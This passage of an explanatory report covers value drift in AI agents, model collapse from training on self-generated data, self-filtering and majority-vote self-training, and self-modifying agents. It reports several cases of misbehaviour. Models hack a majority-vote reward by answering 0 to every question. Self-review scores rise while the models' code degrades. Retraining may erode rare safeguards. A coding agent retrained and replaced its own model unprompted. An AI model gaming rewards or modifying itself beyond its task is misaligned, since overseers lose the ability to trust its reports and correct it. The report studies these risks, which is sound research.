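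Models did better when they had a fact to rely on. In a customer service test, a system message stated whether a user had passed an identity check. Five of the seven models never changed an account without a valid check. Those five included models that readily gave up correct answers under pressure.

### When a change in values is drift

A change in what an agent treats as worth pursuing is value drift if the agent, judging by its starting values, would not endorse it. *Value Drift*, a wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, describes it as a change in values or goals, often in unintended ways. Endorsement is a more useful standard than intention because a developer may never have considered the case in question.

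Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills starts out committed to treating suppliers fairly and pays them in order of date. It then learns that late payments can bankrupt small suppliers, so it begins to pay small suppliers first. Judging by its original concern for fairness, the agent would probably endorse the new priority. If it instead comes to favour the suppliers who complain most, because complaints fill its context, an agent judging by that original concern would probably reject the change.

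To judge whether an agent has drifted, we have to compare its current values with its starting values, not just its most recent ones. An agent might accept a hundred small changes, each seeming reasonable after the one before, and end up with priorities it would have rejected at the start.

Values can drift even if nobody alters them. An agent forms its values in familiar situations, and they may not settle what to do in an unfamiliar one. Something else, such as habit or the behaviour of nearby agents, then determines what it does. For example, an agent that learned to protect privacy in conversations with one person might join a thousand agents that share a message board. If it decides what to keep private by copying the others, its idea of privacy has changed for a reason it might not have endorsed under its earlier values. A fast and lasting change of surroundings is enough to create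 this risk for people and AI agents alike. An agent that recognised the risk could leave the question open until it had thought about it or asked someone.

An agent can abandon an assigned goal without its values drifting. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but tended to keep to those values.

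### Why no outcome reveals a value error

If an agent believes that an exchange rate is 1.10 and the bank charges 1.25, the payment exposes the error. There is no similar measurement for a value. Suppose an agent comes to care more about finishing quickly than about catching every mistake. Its records can show that it now finishes sooner and misses more errors, but they can't show whether this is worse, because it is a decline by the agent's old values and an improvement by its new ones.

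A person can still object to the change and correct the agent, but they would be judging the agent's values against their own, which may also be mistaken. The expected-belief rule doesn't help much either, because an agent that expects to care less about accuracy next year contradicts itself only if it also thinks its future values will be wiser than its present ones. He and colleagues found more entrenchment on contested opinions than on forecasts, so models' reasoning may be least reliable where no outcome can expose the problem.

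A developer could test for endorsement by asking a fresh copy of the agent, before a run, which kinds of reasons should change its priorities. If the agent's priorities changed during the run, the developer could compare the reasons for the change with that list. This would work better than showing the fresh copy the whole conversation afterwards, because the conversation might persuade the copy too. But the test would only detect departures from the starting values, so an agent that started with bad values could pass it.

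That limitation is the main argument for allowing values to change. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject includes one on whether value drift is good, bad or neither. Many people who once accepted slavery came to see it as wrong, and few would now call that a failure to preserve their values. On this view, some changes in values are moral learning, and an agent whose values stay fixed can't correct the mistakes in them.

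Someone who defines drift by endorsement can reply that starting values often provide reasons to revise them. A person who already cared about suffering and fairness had reasons to reject slavery once they took the enslaved people's experience seriously. An agent might similarly start with a commitment to accept whatever good arguments support. The disagreement is then about whether the agent must be able to endorse the result from its starting values, or only the process that produced it. The first requirement would rule out any moral discovery that the agent could not already recognise as an improvement, while the second would permit almost any result, including one produced by a clever but mistaken argument.

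## Training on one's own outputs

Clearing an agent's context undoes any shift in belief that the context caused, but it doesn't undo a shift that training on the model's own outputs has built into the weights. Over many generations, such training can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. Model collapse is the clearest case of a system getting worse by learning from its own output, but it depends on whether the old data is kept and how much new data comes from outside.

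### Refitting a normal distribution to its own samples

The simplest generative model is a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose we draw $n$ samples from it and then estimate the mean and variance by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the samples most probable. The estimated mean is the sample average $\bar{x}$, and the estimated variance is the average squared distance from it:

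$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

This tends to be too small, because $\bar{x}$ comes from the same samples and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. The size of the error follows from the identity

$$\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 + n(\bar{x} - \mu)^2.$$

The left side has expected value $n\sigma^2$. The last term has expected value $\sigma^2$, since the mean of $n$ samples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The middle term therefore has expected value $(n-1)\sigma^2$, and dividing by $n$ gives an expected estimate of $(1 - 1/n)\,\sigma^2$.

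Now we draw $n$ new samples from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones, fit again, and repeat. Each generation shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after $t$ generations

$$E[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma^2.$$

With 100 samples per generation, $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the variance is left after 100 generations.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the estimate unbiased, so the expected variance stays at $\sigma^2$. But the variance still shrinks toward zero in practically every run. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor that is 1 on average. If the factor is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, then after two generations the variance is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 or 2.25 times the original. These four outcomes average 1, but three of them are below 1. Over time, the average depends on fewer and fewer runs with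 very large variances, while the rest approach zero. With 100 samples per generation and the unbiased estimate, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations. With maximum likelihood, it has about 13%.

Rare events disappear much sooner. Suppose that 1% of the original data is of some unusual kind, and that each generation of the model reproduces the frequencies in its 100 training samples. The chance that the first 100 samples contain no unusual cases is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If they contain none, the model gives such cases a probability of zero, and no later generation can produce them. After ten generations, unusual cases have disappeared in about 84% of runs, while the expected variance of the normal distribution has fallen by only 10%.

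Common events are much less likely to disappear than rare ones. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that an item occurring $\lambda$ times in the original data has at least a $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$ probability of surviving $k$ generations. A word that occurs 1,000 times would have a more than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations.

### The first experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of collapse in a language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each passage of the training text, and trained the next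 model on these continuations. They then repeated the process.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports the damage as a change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on model outputs with none of the original data, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline in performance was minor. In one example, the ninth generation was given a passage about medieval church towers and produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

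Even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia text better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. Generating text by searching for likely continuations, instead of sampling at random, probably also sped up the loss of variety.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of preference in image models. When models trained only on images sampled without preference, quality and variety declined. Faces had visible artifacts within five generations, and handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth. When sampling was biased towards typical images, the digits stayed realistic but lost variety faster.

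The normal distribution illustrates how much this preference matters. If each generation samples with only 70% of its fitted variance, the expected variance after five generations is $0.7^5$, or 17% of the original, regardless of the number of samples. Without the preference, the expected variance under maximum likelihood takes about $0.69n$ generations to halve, where $n$ is the number of samples per generation. For a million samples, that is 690,000 generations.

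Alemohammad and colleagues also found that adding the same real images to every generation's training data only slowed the decline. Adding enough fresh real images each time prevented it. The models' quality then settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model had been.

### Keeping the old data

In the simplest version of the loop, each generation's data replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new data to the old. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Replacing the data made each generation worse at predicting the original stories, while accumulating it kept the error level or reduced it. To check whether the accumulated datasets helped only because they were larger, the researchers also tried purely synthetic datasets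 that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly. (OpenAI models had written the original stories, so "real" data here means the original data rather than human writing.)

We can see why accumulation helps by following the estimated mean of the normal distribution. In each generation $i$, the average of the $n$ new samples differs from the current mean by a random error $\varepsilon_i$ with variance of about $\sigma^2/n$. If the new samples replace the old ones, the mean moves by the full $\varepsilon_i$. These errors add up, so after $t$ generations the expected squared error is $t\sigma^2/n$.

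If the data accumulates, the new samples make up only $1/i$ of the total and move the mean by only $\varepsilon_i/i$. Ignoring small changes in the variance, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times that of the first estimate if new data replaces the old, but only 1.63 times if the data accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression.

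Someone who discards the old data could also limit the error by making each new dataset larger. The squared error of the mean is then the sum of $\sigma^2/n_t$ over the generations, which stays finite only if the sample size $n_t$ grows sufficiently faster than linearly in $t$. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) consider this too expensive and propose, in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, a filter that selects samples to pull the estimate back towards the truth. But the filter learns from examples that a person or a machine has labelled as good or bad, so it needs an external signal unless the model supplies the labels itself.

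An error that stays bounded can still grow larger than the first model's. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. Alemohammad and colleagues had also kept all their real faces while adding a growing collection of synthetic ones, and their models still got worse. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit in theory and gets notably worse in experiments, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues count any continuing growth in the distance from the real data.

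*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating and preventing the decline in models trained on their own outputs. A method mitigates the decline if it keeps it within a limit, and prevents it if later models are at least as good as the first. According to the paper, no method known as of 2024 prevented the decline in a closed loop without outside knowledge.

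### How much real data is enough

A system that receives some fresh real data can do better than limit its error. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a normal distribution whose training data accumulates. Each new batch contains real and synthetic samples, and the model can't tell them apart. For them, avoiding collapse means that the estimates converge to the true mean and variance. They proved that this happens if and only if

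$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty,$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the expected real share of batch $t$, $n_t$ is the size of the batch, and $N_{t+1}$ is the total amount of data after adding it. Each term is the fraction of all the data that consists of newly added real samples.

If the batches are equal in size, $n_t/N_{t+1}$ shrinks roughly like $1/t$. Any fixed share of real data is then enough, because the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. The share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of about $1/\ln t$ is enough, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ is not. At the 10,000th batch, these shares are 11% and 1%. With a share of $1/\sqrt{t}$, the number of real samples still grows without limit, but the number of synthetic samples that repeat the model's early errors grows much faster.

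The theorem concerns infinitely many batches, and convergence can be extremely slow. The table shows how many times larger the dataset must eventually become to halve the squared error of the mean.

| Real share of each new batch | Growth in data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 2 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | about $10^{15}$ times |
| None | No amount is enough |

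When only a small share of the data is real, the error can also rise before it falls. In one of Turgeman and Tirer's examples, it rose by 25% when a tenth of the new data was real. They also calculated that, with a million samples and 5% to 10% real data, using a perfect detector to remove the synthetic samples would make the estimate as accurate as having about a thousand times as much real data.

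With no new real data, the error neither vanishes nor grows without limit. The expected variance stays above $1 - 2/n$ of the original, where $n$ is the number of original samples. For 100 samples, this bound is 98%, whereas replacement leaves 37% after 100 generations. But the estimate of the mean never becomes more accurate than the first one, however much data the model generates.

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, found a similar result for a much wider class of distributions and a fixed number of samples per generation. The distribution collapses to a single point without outside samples, but if they make up any constant share of the data, it remains correct on average, though noisier than the original.

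These theorems assume that models sample from their fitted distributions without favouring typical outputs, and Turgeman and Tirer's also assumes that a normal distribution describes the data exactly. Real models violate both assumptions. When Turgeman and Tirer trained an image model repeatedly, later generations improved on the first with every fixed share of real data they tried. But at low shares the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that one approximation used in such models, cutting the generation process short, can make them drift progressively further from the real data even when each generation receives fresh samples.

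Other work is more pessimistic about small amounts of synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This could be compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's result if the flaws in the synthetic data stay the same in one case and shrink as the model improves in the other. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also concludes that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. The theory therefore explains well why fresh data helps, but it doesn't give a percentage that a developer could safely use.

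### Losses that overall measures miss

Variance can be a poor warning sign of model collapse. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained each image model on images generated by the previous one, and measured how far each new image was from the nearest one in the training data. When they started with 32,768 real images, the early models produced new images, but after several generations the models could only copy their training data. When they started with 1,024, the first model was already copying.

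The generated images had gathered into many small clusters but still covered about the same range, so the variance was not very informative. Entropy, which here measures how densely the images are packed, was a better predictor, and its correlation with the logarithm of the distance score was 0.91. Choosing more varied images for training slowed the change.

A category can also keep its size while its typical members become rarer. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports a test on images of clothing. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference level. Noise in the synthetic data can cause this by pushing images of other items into the bag category and making the real bags less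 typical.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict such losses without running all six generations. They trained many models for a single generation, measured how the output depended on the mix of training data, and combined the results mathematically. Their main tests used simple two-dimensional data with 128 examples per generation, and they counted a loss as a failure if the core of a rare group fell below half its original share. For nine of the ten model types, the predicted chance of failure was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, the error was 16.4 points because that model's behaviour changed from one generation to the next. A developer could use such a method before starting a long series of retraining runs, but would still need real examples to define what the rare group should look like.

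### Models that learn from one another

Models increasingly train on other models' outputs as well as their own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second learns from the first. In each round of training, new data replaces the old. The paper defines collapse as an error much larger than the model would have had after training on the same amount of real data.

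A model that trains on fresh real data can still collapse if it also trains on the outputs of a model that has no connection to real data, even indirectly. Suppose model A trains on fresh real data and model B trains only on A's outputs. Neither collapses, even though B's connection to real data is only indirect. Model C trains only on its own outputs, so its errors grow without limit. Model D trains on both fresh real data and C's outputs, and it collapses too, because it keeps absorbing part of C's growing error.

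A model that is never retrained also counts as a stable source in this framework. It may contain errors, but they don't grow. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad family of other statistical models, but only when all the models are learning the same thing. Models with different goals or training methods could influence one another in ways the theory does not describe.

### What carries over to an agent

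Model collapse occurs through changes to a model's weights, so an agent whose weights stay fixed cannot undergo it, however long it runs. But an agent may be at risk if its developer periodically retrains it on logs of its own work. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that this training loop can also arise from repeatedly fine-tuning a model that was first trained on real data, which is the case closest to retraining an agent on its logs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats collapse as the main risk of training agents on data they generate, and describes continued use of human data as the standard remedy.

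An agent's logs, unlike the purely synthetic data in the simplest experiments, include inputs the agent didn't generate. An agent that processes invoices, for example, keeps receiving unusual ones at the same rate whatever it has learned. But retraining can still remove its unusual responses. Suppose the agent asks an accountant about 1% of invoices, and its developer retrains it on a random 100 of its decisions. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows the agent asking for help. In that case, a model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would never ask again. A real model probably would not forget so completely after one round, because its earlier training still influences it, but the habit could weaken with each round.

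An agent that chooses its own tasks or reading has less of this protection. If it stops looking for a certain kind of problem, that kind will disappear from its inputs too.

With larger logs, chance alone would rarely remove a habit that appears in 1% of decisions, such as asking for help, because 10,000 decisions would include about 100 examples. Agents also go through few generations of training, since even with monthly retraining, 100 would take more than eight years. The greater danger is consistently favoring certain kinds of runs when choosing what to train on. For example, keeping only the fastest runs will tend to exclude those in which the agent stopped to ask the accountant, and collecting more data won't fix this.

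The argument that errors lead to drift requires the errors to tend in the same direction. Errors in the estimated mean are equally likely to go either way, but rare behaviour tends to disappear and not return. Some of an agent's most important safeguards may be rare, such as refusing an unusual request or stopping before an irreversible action. Repeated retraining could weaken these safeguards while the agent's ordinary work stayed the same or improved. Counting how often the agent asks for help might not reveal the problem, because it could keep asking at the same rate but about the wrong cases, much as the number of bag images stayed the same while their typical form changed.

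Logs also contain information from outside the agent, such as test results, users' corrections and text written by other people. How much this helps depends on how the developer uses it. If training teaches the model to reproduce only its own actions, a failed test in the log does not necessarily discourage the action that caused the failure. If the developer removes runs that failed their tests, the test results affect the weights as an external signal. Filtering by the agent's own judgement adds no external signal, though it may still improve the training data.

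Given these results, the safest approach is to keep the original training examples, add new ones that people or reliable tests have checked, and make sure the training set still includes rare but important responses. Examples from an earlier, unchanged version of the agent can also limit how far later versions drift, but they can't correct the earlier version's mistakes.

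## Training on one's own judgements

A developer who retrains an agent on its own work can use the model to select which outputs to train on. The model might answer a question many times and count the answers as votes, score each answer, or discard the answers that fail its own review. Unlike training on every output, these methods can make the model more accurate without an external signal.

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Training on unfiltered outputs teaches the next model to reproduce $p$, errors included. If the model instead accepts each answer with probability $r(x, y)$ and trains only on what it accepts, the next model learns to reproduce

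$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,r(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,r(x, y')}.$$

Answers that the model accepts more readily than average become more common, and the others become rarer.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this benefit a name and a formal definition. If $J$ is average accuracy, the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap} = J(q) - J(p).$$

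Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its review accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones pass, so 64% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 24 points. For an accuracy of $a$ and acceptance rates of $s$ for right answers and $f$ for wrong ones,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{a(1-a)(s-f)}{as + (1-a)f}.$$

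The gap is zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, however strict it is. It is also zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong, because selecting among its answers cannot change its accuracy. If the model accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, the gap is negative. Selection is less demanding than self-correction because the model only has to recognise a right answer among its attempts, not repair a wrong one.

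Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families answer each question 128 times and judge every answer. On maths problems, filtering answers by these judgements did not raise the smallest models' accuracy with nearly any method of judging. With some methods, the share of errors that filtering removed grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. Even when a solution is easy to check in principle, filtering does not help a model that cannot carry out the check. On small Sudoku puzzles, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter version, which solved 2.1%, gained nothing.

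Repeating the process soon stops helping. If the acceptance rates in the example stayed at 80% and 30%, each round would multiply the odds of a right answer by 8/3, and accuracy would exceed 90% after three rounds. In practice, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K, in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The wrong answers that pass a review are mostly those the model tends to accept, and training on them makes them more common. The chance of finding at least one right answer among many attempts also fell, probably because the models had discarded rare right answers.

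### The gap for facts

On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one point in every Qwen2 model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. They suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, so reviewing its answer adds little.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) seem to find the opposite. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

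The two results are compatible because in most of the later tests, the model judged answers it was given. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they showed it scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own attempts equally well, and had an even chance of getting each game right, 87% of the attempts it accepted would be correct. But it may consistently produce the correct score for half the games and never for the rest, in which case filtering would have no correct attempts to select for the games it gets wrong.

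A model may also be unusually bad at rejecting its own wrong answers, since it already rates them as plausible. In a test on weekly song charts, models rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later.

Self-review can also lag behind what a model has learned. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training had not taught them that the old answer was now wrong. An agent retrained on a new exchange rate might therefore use it correctly and still approve records that contain the old one.

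### Rewarding the majority answer

Voting needs no separate review. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, turned it into a majority-vote reward for reinforcement learning. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers each of 16 questions 32 times.
2. For each question, a program takes the most common final answer as the correct one.
3. A response earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
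4. An update to the weights makes responses with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose that 16 of the 32 responses to a question give the answer 12, ten give 15, and six give something else. The responses that give 12 get a reward of 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and the others get 0, which is 0.5 below it. If the right answer is 15, training on this question makes the model less likely to give it. Once all 32 responses agree, they all get the same reward and the question has no further effect.

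The method relies on the most common answer being right more often than a single response. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems and tested it on competition problems that were not in those sets. Accuracy peaked at roughly double the original model's. For two of the training sets, this peak matched the one reached by the same kind of training with known answers.

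On the third and largest set, accuracy climbed for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with known answers kept improving the model. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other sets when training continued for more than two passes through the data. When accuracy collapsed, the reward the model gave itself suddenly jumped. Its responses had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The reward measures only agreement, so giving the same answer to every question is the surest way to earn it.

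### Answering 0 to everything

This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every response to both problems gave 0 as the final answer, so every response matched the majority and earned the full reward.

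The model still had the knowledge it needed for these two problems, but training had taught it to ignore that knowledge when it stated its answer. A person who read the reasoning would notice this immediately. The reward, however, depended only on the final answers.

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned of this shortcut and proposed rewarding the reasoning as well. Their method measures how consistently the steps of a response point to its own final answer rather than to the answers of other responses. Llama 3.2 3B trained this way scored 51.2% on a maths test, close to the 51.8% it scored when trained with known answers. But once every response gives the answer 0, there is no other answer to compare with, so the consistency measure is no longer informative. The method therefore also rewards exploring unlikely steps, which is meant to keep the answers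 varied.

How well majority-vote reward works also depends heavily on the model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra training in maths improved reliably. A general Qwen model improved on science problems for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse on maths. A base version of Llama did improve under majority-vote reward after the researchers first trained it on worked solutions with verified answers, and it improved more if it had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Its improvement therefore depended partly on an external signal provided before the self-training began.

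### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on majority-vote answers works surprisingly well, given that the majority is often wrong on hard problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to batching. Training adds up the gradients from every question in a batch, then updates the shared weights once. In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

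If a batch has 64 wrong votes and each adds an error of one unit to the update, the errors total 64 units when they all point the same way. When their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ units. The useful parts of the update partly share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh errors with unrelated directions.

Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the majority-vote update pointed the same way as the update from known answers, within measurement error. The direction depended far more on what the errors in the rewards had in common than on how many there were. Changing 20% of the correct rewards at random did not alter the direction, but changing the same share according to response length reduced the agreement to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated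 directions. At 31%, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

The updates also helped on problems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. On a broader set of 500 problems, majority-vote reward raised the accuracy of a 64-response vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while reward based on known answers raised it to 84.5%.

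Rahman and colleagues had already found that some models tolerate many wrong labels. They replaced the correct answers to some of the training questions with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, but Llama models got worse at 50%, so the errors may not cancel out in every model.

### Which answer locks in

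In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on ten-option multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer was one letter. In most runs, they trained a model on a single question until it gave one letter a probability of 95%. In other runs, they trained on larger sets of questions for 300 steps. The models settled on an answer to 1,792 of these questions and never changed to another.

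If two answers are close at the start, chance in the first few votes can decide which one wins. Each win makes the next more likely, so a small lead soon becomes permanent. The probability that the initial runner-up wins is approximately

$$P\left(Z > \frac{\zeta_0 + B}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two leading probabilities, $\eta$ is the effective size of each update, and $\sigma$ measures the randomness of the votes. $B$ is a correction for the other eight answers. Because all the answers depend on the same weights, making an unpopular answer less likely can drag down one of the leaders with it.

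Suppose the leader starts at 40% and the runner-up at 35%, so that $\zeta_0 = \ln(40/35) = 0.13$. If $B$ is zero and the denominator is 0.25, the runner-up wins about 30% of the time. Smaller updates would make the leader win more often, whether or not the leader is right.

Hwang and colleagues made their main predictions before training, using a simulation based on the same account. These predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards, with Brier scores 0.057 to 0.084 lower in the main comparisons. The formula was almost as accurate as the simulation when no third answer competed with the first two. Leaving out $B$ made the formula's predictions much worse. The experiments did not cover long reasoning or open-ended answers.

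The two papers hardly conflict. Wilson and colleagues describe the average effect of large batches of varied questions, while Hwang and colleagues describe what happens to a single question that the model practises repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues also expect problems when training keeps returning to the same questions. Hwang and colleagues agree that questions influence one another. When 64 questions shared a training run, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when each question had its own run. Sharing a run therefore changes which answers win, but it doesn't necessarily lead to better ones.

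Neither paper tested the slide towards answering 0. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted 20 steps, while the collapses came after 400 or more. Still, their account suggests why collapse is hard to reverse. A habit of answering 0 pushes the weights in a similar direction on every question, so a larger batch would not cancel it. An agent is probably most at risk if it trains repeatedly on the same few tasks, because a mistake can become fixed and leave it almost certain of a wrong answer.

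### Self-review against a compiler

The natural remedy is to filter the training data with something outside the model. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared external filters with self-review in four small code models over five rounds of training. In each round, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. The external filters either checked that Python could compile a program, which mainly tests its syntax, or applied fixed rules about length and repetition. The self-review filters kept the quarter of programs that were most predictable to the model or that it scored highest.

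The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a programming test, with the best filter of each kind.

| Model | Before training | No filter | External filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

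Every model got much worse with every filter. Self-review ended ahead of the external filters in three of the four models, but that lead did not hold on a second programming test, where two of the models did best with no filter. The comparison was also uneven, because self-review kept one program in four, while the compiler accepted about nine in ten of Qwen's programs by the last round.

In the last round, 89.8% of the Qwen programs that passed the compiler ran successfully, compared with 32.0% of those selected by self-review and 33.4% of unfiltered programs. (The paper also gives 89.8% as the share of programs that the compiler accepted, so the success rate may not be an independent measurement.) By this measure, the model's review was no longer filtering out bad programs. Its scores for its own code rose while the code got worse. Song, Cai and Zhao prove that the gap is zero, and the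 reviewer has no effect, when it accepts everything the model is likely to write at the same rate.

They also give a condition under which self-review would be safe. If the model's probability of accepting an output never differs from a good external reviewer's by more than $\varepsilon$, and the external reviewer accepts at least a share $z$ of the model's outputs on each task, the training data they select differ by at most a fraction $\varepsilon/z$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 10% of the data when the external reviewer accepts half the outputs, and 50% when it accepts only a tenth. The same errors of judgement therefore do more harm as the model's work gets worse.

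### How small an external signal can be

Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable training requires external verification. Their experiment shows only that a compile check and a few style rules are not enough. The main comparison did not include unit tests, which run a program and check its results, so it does not show how much verification would be enough.

The formula for the gap explains why the compiler helped so little. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, and all of those compile, but so do 89% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the programs that compile raises the share of correct programs from 10% to only 11%. If unit tests accepted all the correct programs and 5% of the wrong ones, filtering with them would raise the share to 69%. Even a perfectly reliable external check can be nearly useless if most wrong outputs also pass it.

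The smallest signal that prevented a decline in these studies was used to decide when to stop training, not to filter the training data. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when accuracy has peaked, so a developer can stop there and keep the best version. At an accuracy of 40%, the result on 500 such problems would typically be off by about two points, so a collapse would be obvious. Their largest training set had more than 17,000 problems, none of which needed a known answer.

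Stopping the training prevents the decline but also ends the improvement. It protects only the behaviour that the test problems measure, which may not include rare safeguards such as asking the accountant about an unusual invoice.

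## Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and instructions

An agent could also stop asking the accountant without any retraining if it saved a rule not to ask. A self-evolving agent changes itself in such ways based on its experience. It may add notes to its memory, edit the standing instructions it reads before every task, write new tools, or change its workflow, meaning the order of its steps or the way several copies share the work. Changing its weights usually takes a developer, but not always. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance job retrained and replaced the model that also ran its own future instances, though nobody had told it to.

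### From a useful lesson to a later harm

Most of these agents save what they learn in a loop:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. It gets feedback from a user, a program or its own review.
3. It reflects, writing down what it should do differently.
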